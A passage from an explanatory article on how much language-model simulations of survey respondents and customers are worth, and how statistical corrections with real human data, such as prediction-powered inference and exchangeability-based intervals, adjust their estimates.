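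The models in that study were small or date from 2024, and a better simulator would save more. The study is more useful for deciding how to divide human answers between improving the simulator and correcting it. A developer can't use the same answers for both, because a model fine-tuned on someone's answer will reproduce it unusually well, so the measured error will be too small. With 1,000 answers from the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using a larger share for fine-tuning sometimes gave more precise estimates, but with more bias and less consistent results.

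This advice applies to estimating one number. The correction changes the average but leaves each simulated answer as it was, so it doesn't help a developer who needs realistic simulated customers to talk to an agent. For that use, the researchers recommend using all the human answers for fine-tuning.

Applying the same correction to every group can also make some groups' estimates worse. In the diet survey, correcting the overall average reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. If a simulator is 10 points too high for men and accurate for women, the average correction is 5 points, which leaves both groups off by 5. The retailer would have the same problem if it applied to everyone a correction measured mostly on speakers of Standard American English.

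### The same correction for robots

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction-powered inference to evaluate a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. Its method, SureSim, pairs each real test with a simulated one that uses the same object and starting position. The team ran 60 paired tests, then simulated hundreds more objects.

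SureSim used simulations to reduce the number of real tests needed by more than 25% for a policy whose real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. The formula for the best weight on the simulator gives a reduction of about 52% at that correlation. SureSim's reduction is smaller partly because it gives the simulator full weight and uses wider intervals that are guaranteed to hold even for small samples.

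A second policy had a correlation of 0.59 across four starting positions, and the saving was just over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and there was no saving. The simulator apparently reproduced the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but not the smaller differences among the easy ones. The correlations near 0.99 reported for world models don't show whether this method will help, because they measure agreement on average scores across policies, while SureSim depends on predicting the results of individual tests of one policy.

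The additional simulated objects came from an online collection, and the real ones came from a different source. Badithela and colleagues removed the simulated objects that had no real counterpart, but the guarantee still assumes that both sets come from one population. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

### What a simulator is worth in respondents

A developer may have only a simulator's guess at the overall percentages, without an answer for each person. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measure such guesses in units of real people. If a share θ_k of the population would choose option k, the variance of one random person's answer is

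V = Σ_k θ_k (1 − θ_k)

which is 0.48 for a 60/40 question. The average squared error of n random people, added up over the options, is V/n. Let G be the simulator's average squared error over many questions, added up in the same way. The simulator's worth in respondents is the number of people whose answers would be equally accurate:

r = V/G

If a simulator is typically off by 10 points on each option of a 60/40 question, G is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and r is 24.

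To combine the simulator with n real people, the developer treats its guess as w extra respondents and takes the weighted average. The people's sampling error has nothing to do with the simulator's error, so the squared errors simply add:

average squared error = (nV + w²G) / (n + w)²

If we set w to r and replace G with V/r, the numerator becomes (n + r)V and the whole expression simplifies to V/(n + r), which is the squared error of a sample of n + r real people. With 100 real people and a simulator worth 23 people (r = 23), adding the simulator reduces the typical error on a 60/40 question from 4.9 to 4.4 percentage points. With 1,000 real people, the same simulator reduces it only from 1.55 to 1.53.

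The gain is larger when real data are very scarce. Suppose the retailer's agent succeeds with 40% of AAVE speakers. An estimate from 20 labelled chats is typically off by 11 points, and a simulator that is typically off by 10 points is as informative as 24 chats. Combining them is as informative as 44 chats and gives a typical error of 7.4 points. The retailer wouldn't need to know r, the number of chats the simulator is worth, exactly. Compared with ignoring the simulator, any weight up to 2r lowers the average squared error, and a weight of 3r raises it by at most 12.5%.

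Bang and colleagues asked 16 models from six developers to estimate the percentages for 961 questions from seven older survey programmes. They also used 250 post-cutoff questions, from polls taken in October and November 2026:

| Source of the estimate | Worth on older surveys | Worth on new polls |
|---|---|---|
| The same share for every option | 4 | 5 |
| Weakest model | 6 | 7 |
| Real answers to the same question from another population | 10 | 17 (24 questions only) |
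| Strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 | 49 |
| All 16 models combined | 25 | 50 |

Even the best model is therefore as informative as a sample of a few dozen people. Averaging its answers across 16 separate personas didn't help, since the average was as informative as a sample of 22 people.

The scores behind these averages differ widely by place. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 79 people on American questions from one collection and 45 on the European Social Survey, but only 17 on surveys of African and Latin American countries and 13 on a collection of questions from around the world. The five open models in the study were worth between 5 and 8 on those last three. Scores on the new polls are higher partly because most of those polls took place in the United States and Western Europe. Memory may also inflate some scores. The best model was worth 345 people on 21 questions from the General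 Social Survey, which researchers cite very often.

A stand-in's worth is also an average over questions. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than 23 people on about three-quarters of the older questions, but half of its total squared error came from the worst tenth. A developer can't tell in advance whether a new question will fall in that tenth.

### Why agreement between models is poor evidence

Combined, the 16 models were worth 25 people, only slightly more than the best model alone. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have been worth 207. Adding a second model to a stronger one raised its worth by a median of 2.7%, compared with 1 to 3% for running the same model twice.

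The models share most of their errors, probably because they learned from mostly the same public text and lack the same information. The average squared distance from the true percentages was 0.028 for one of the two strongest models and 0.031 for the other. If their errors were unrelated, the average squared distance between them would be the sum, 0.059. It was 0.011, so the two models were much closer to each other than to the truth. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

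Because language models can share errors, a retailer that gets an estimate of 70% from one model and 71% from another has learned little about whether 70% is right. The same doubt applies when one language model grades another's simulated customers, although Bang and colleagues measured shared errors only in survey percentages and ratings of AI replies.

### Real answers to related questions

When a model's answers to two related questions share an error, a developer who knows the real answer to one can use it to correct the other. Suppose the model predicts that 50% of customers would let an agent change their address and 40% would let it issue refunds. A survey finds that the true figure for address changes is 42%. If the model generally overestimates customers' willingness to let agents act for them, its refund figure is probably also about 8 points too high, so a better estimate is 40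 − 8 = 32%.

For two errors of equal size with correlation ρ, this correction multiplies the simulator's worth by 1 / (2(1 − ρ)), while averaging with a second model multiplies it by 2 / (1 + ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, correcting with a real answer makes the simulator worth 2.5 times as much, and averaging with a second model makes it worth 11% more. The correction lowers the simulator's worth when the correlation is below 0.5.

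A capable model can make such adjustments if its prompt includes the real results. On 246 questions from weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were as informative as a sample of 31 people when it worked alone, and 33 when it was combined with 12 other models. The equivalent sample rose to 39 people when the prompt included the real results of three other questions from the same poll, and to 51 when it included half of the poll. The gain was largest when the prompt included a closely related question, such as one about another politician's popularity.

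Some of this gain may not reflect public opinion. On most of the same questions, results from other pollsters in the same week raised the model's worth only from 30 to 31, while results from the same poll raised it to 54. Questions in one poll share respondents and methods, so the model may be partly predicting that poll's quirks, as Bang and colleagues acknowledge.

Overall results also help with estimates for subgroups. Using the overall result as the estimate for every group was as accurate as surveying 15 members of that group. Five of the eleven GPT and Claude models were less accurate than this when asked about the groups directly, which fits Ratto's finding, and the best matched a survey of 27 members. When Claude Fable 5.2 also received the overall result, it matched a survey of 163. Most of the improvement comes from simple arithmetic. Adding the model's predicted difference between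 the group and the whole population to the real overall result matched a survey of 116.

Both the gain from using overall results and the small benefit from combining models held up on two later polls that the researchers had set aside. But the subgroups were familiar, such as women, Black adults and Republicans. The training text presumably contains many polls that compare these groups, which makes them a much easier case than AAVE speakers' views on refunds.

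These results don't justify interviewing fewer people on each question and simulating the rest. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people every question and adding the model's guess was worth 81 people per question. Asking 100 people half the questions and simulating the other half was worth 72. A recent poll on the same question is better than either. For 44 repeated questions, the previous poll, typically 12 days old, was worth 286 people.

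### Corrections learned from other questions or groups

If the retailer has no sample of AAVE speakers, it can only measure the simulator's error on other customers and assume the error is similar. When the errors differ, the correction can make the estimate worse. If the simulator is 9 points too high for existing customers and 2 points too low for the new AAVE speakers, subtracting 9 turns a 2-point error into an 11-point one.

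Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, train a correction on known human answers, using many simulated answers to each question instead of one. In their tests, the correction cut the error in population averages by up to 58%, but it comes with no guarantee for a new population.

Other researchers use a simulator's past errors to decide how uncertain its results are. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) limits the number of simulated answers so that the confidence interval around the result is wide enough to allow for the simulator's bias. The researchers use questions with known human results to find the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still contain enough of those results. This number, adjusted for how much the researchers widen the intervals, is the simulator's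 effective sample size.

GPT-4o had an effective sample size of about 58 on American opinion questions. On school mathematics, where models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, all eight models tested had effective sample sizes of about 20 or less. This may be because capable models are poor at reproducing children's mistakes. The models are mostly from 2024 or earlier, and the figures aren't directly comparable with r, which measures average error. When Bang and colleagues applied a formula from this method to their own models, the result was typically a little over half of r, because an interval that must hold for nearly every question has to allow for the questions that models predict poorly.

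Limiting the sample widens the interval but leaves it centred on the simulator's answer. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) instead uses as many simulated answers as possible and estimates the simulator's error directly, so the interval can also shift. In this method, a task is one quantity in one population, such as the agent's success rate with Kenyan customers. For each past task, the developer subtracts the simulated result from the real one to get a gap. Task exchangeability means that reordering the tasks and their data would not change their joint probabilities. In practice, this means nothing distinguishes the new task from the past ones.

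The new gap is then equally likely to have any rank among all the gaps. With 19 past tasks, the new gap has at most a 1-in-20 chance of being the smallest of the 20 and the same chance of being the largest, so it has at least a 90% chance of lying between the smallest and largest past gaps. If those gaps are −14 and +6 percentage points and the simulated success rate is 60%, the interval runs from 46% to 66%. This interval is for the success rate that a real sample would have given. To cover the rate in the whole population, Tan and Zrnic add allowances for sampling error.

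With T past tasks, the highest confidence level available is (T − 1)/(T + 1), which is 95% for 39 tasks and 60% for 4. An example from the American National Election Studies used 33 results from an earlier survey to correct simulated ratings of social and political groups. The uncorrected intervals were far too narrow and missed the real averages, while the corrected intervals contained the real averages at about the intended rate of 85%. The setting was favourable because the new tasks were much the same questions, asked in the next wave of the same survey.

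### Testing the assumption on AAVE speakers

The customer-service experiment by Seshadri and colleagues allows a small test with a group that matters to the retailer. Suppose nobody had measured the agent's success with young AAVE speakers, but the results for four other groups aged 18 to 34 were available. The simulated success rate was 50% for every group:

| Group | Real success | Gap |
|---|---|---|
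| Standard American English | 49.2% | −0.8 points |
| India | 46.2% | −3.8 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | −6.3 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | −6.5 points |
| AAVE (treated as unobserved) | 41.0% | −9.0 points |

Adding the average of the four known gaps to the simulated rate gives about 46%, which cuts the error for AAVE speakers from 9 points to 5. If the retailer had used only its data from speakers of Standard American English, the error would still be 8 points. Using data from several groups therefore helped here, though each real figure has a standard error of about 4 points.

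The interval from the four gaps runs from 43.5 to 49.2% and misses the true 41.0%. This doesn't refute exchangeability, because an interval from four groups should miss up to 40% of the time even if exchangeability holds. But the AAVE gap is the largest of the five, and there are reasons to expect a larger gap for an unobserved group. Groups are seldom missing from a developer's data at random. They may be hard to recruit, write less online, or be people nobody thought to ask, and a language model may have learned less about them for the same reasons.

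Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 79 people on the American collection, but only 17 on the African surveys. If answers vary about equally in both, its typical error was about 2.2 times as large on the African surveys. A 90% interval based on the American errors would then contain the African result only about 55% of the time, assuming the errors are roughly bell-shaped and centred on zero.

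Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% coverage is an average over tasks. The guarantee is still met if the interval always fails for one group in ten and always works for the other nine, and the retailer might be interested in the group where it fails.

Tan and Zrnic also allow the developer to give more weight to similar past tasks. They prove that if the tasks aren't exchangeable, the guaranteed coverage falls by at most an amount that depends on how different the tasks are. Choosing more similar tasks reduces this amount, but the retailer can't calculate it because it doesn't know how the simulator's errors with AAVE speakers are distributed. Exchangeability is a much safer assumption when the developer creates the gap in its data deliberately. For example, if a retailer serves 20 regions and picks one at random to leave untested, that region is exchangeable with the others.

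With a small sample of real AAVE chats, the retailer can calculate one interval from those chats alone and another from the simulator and the past gaps, then keep only the values in both. If each interval misses the true value at most 5% of the time, their overlap misses it at most 10% of the time. If the two intervals don't overlap, the retailer has good evidence that the simulator's errors with AAVE speakers are unlike its errors with everyone else.
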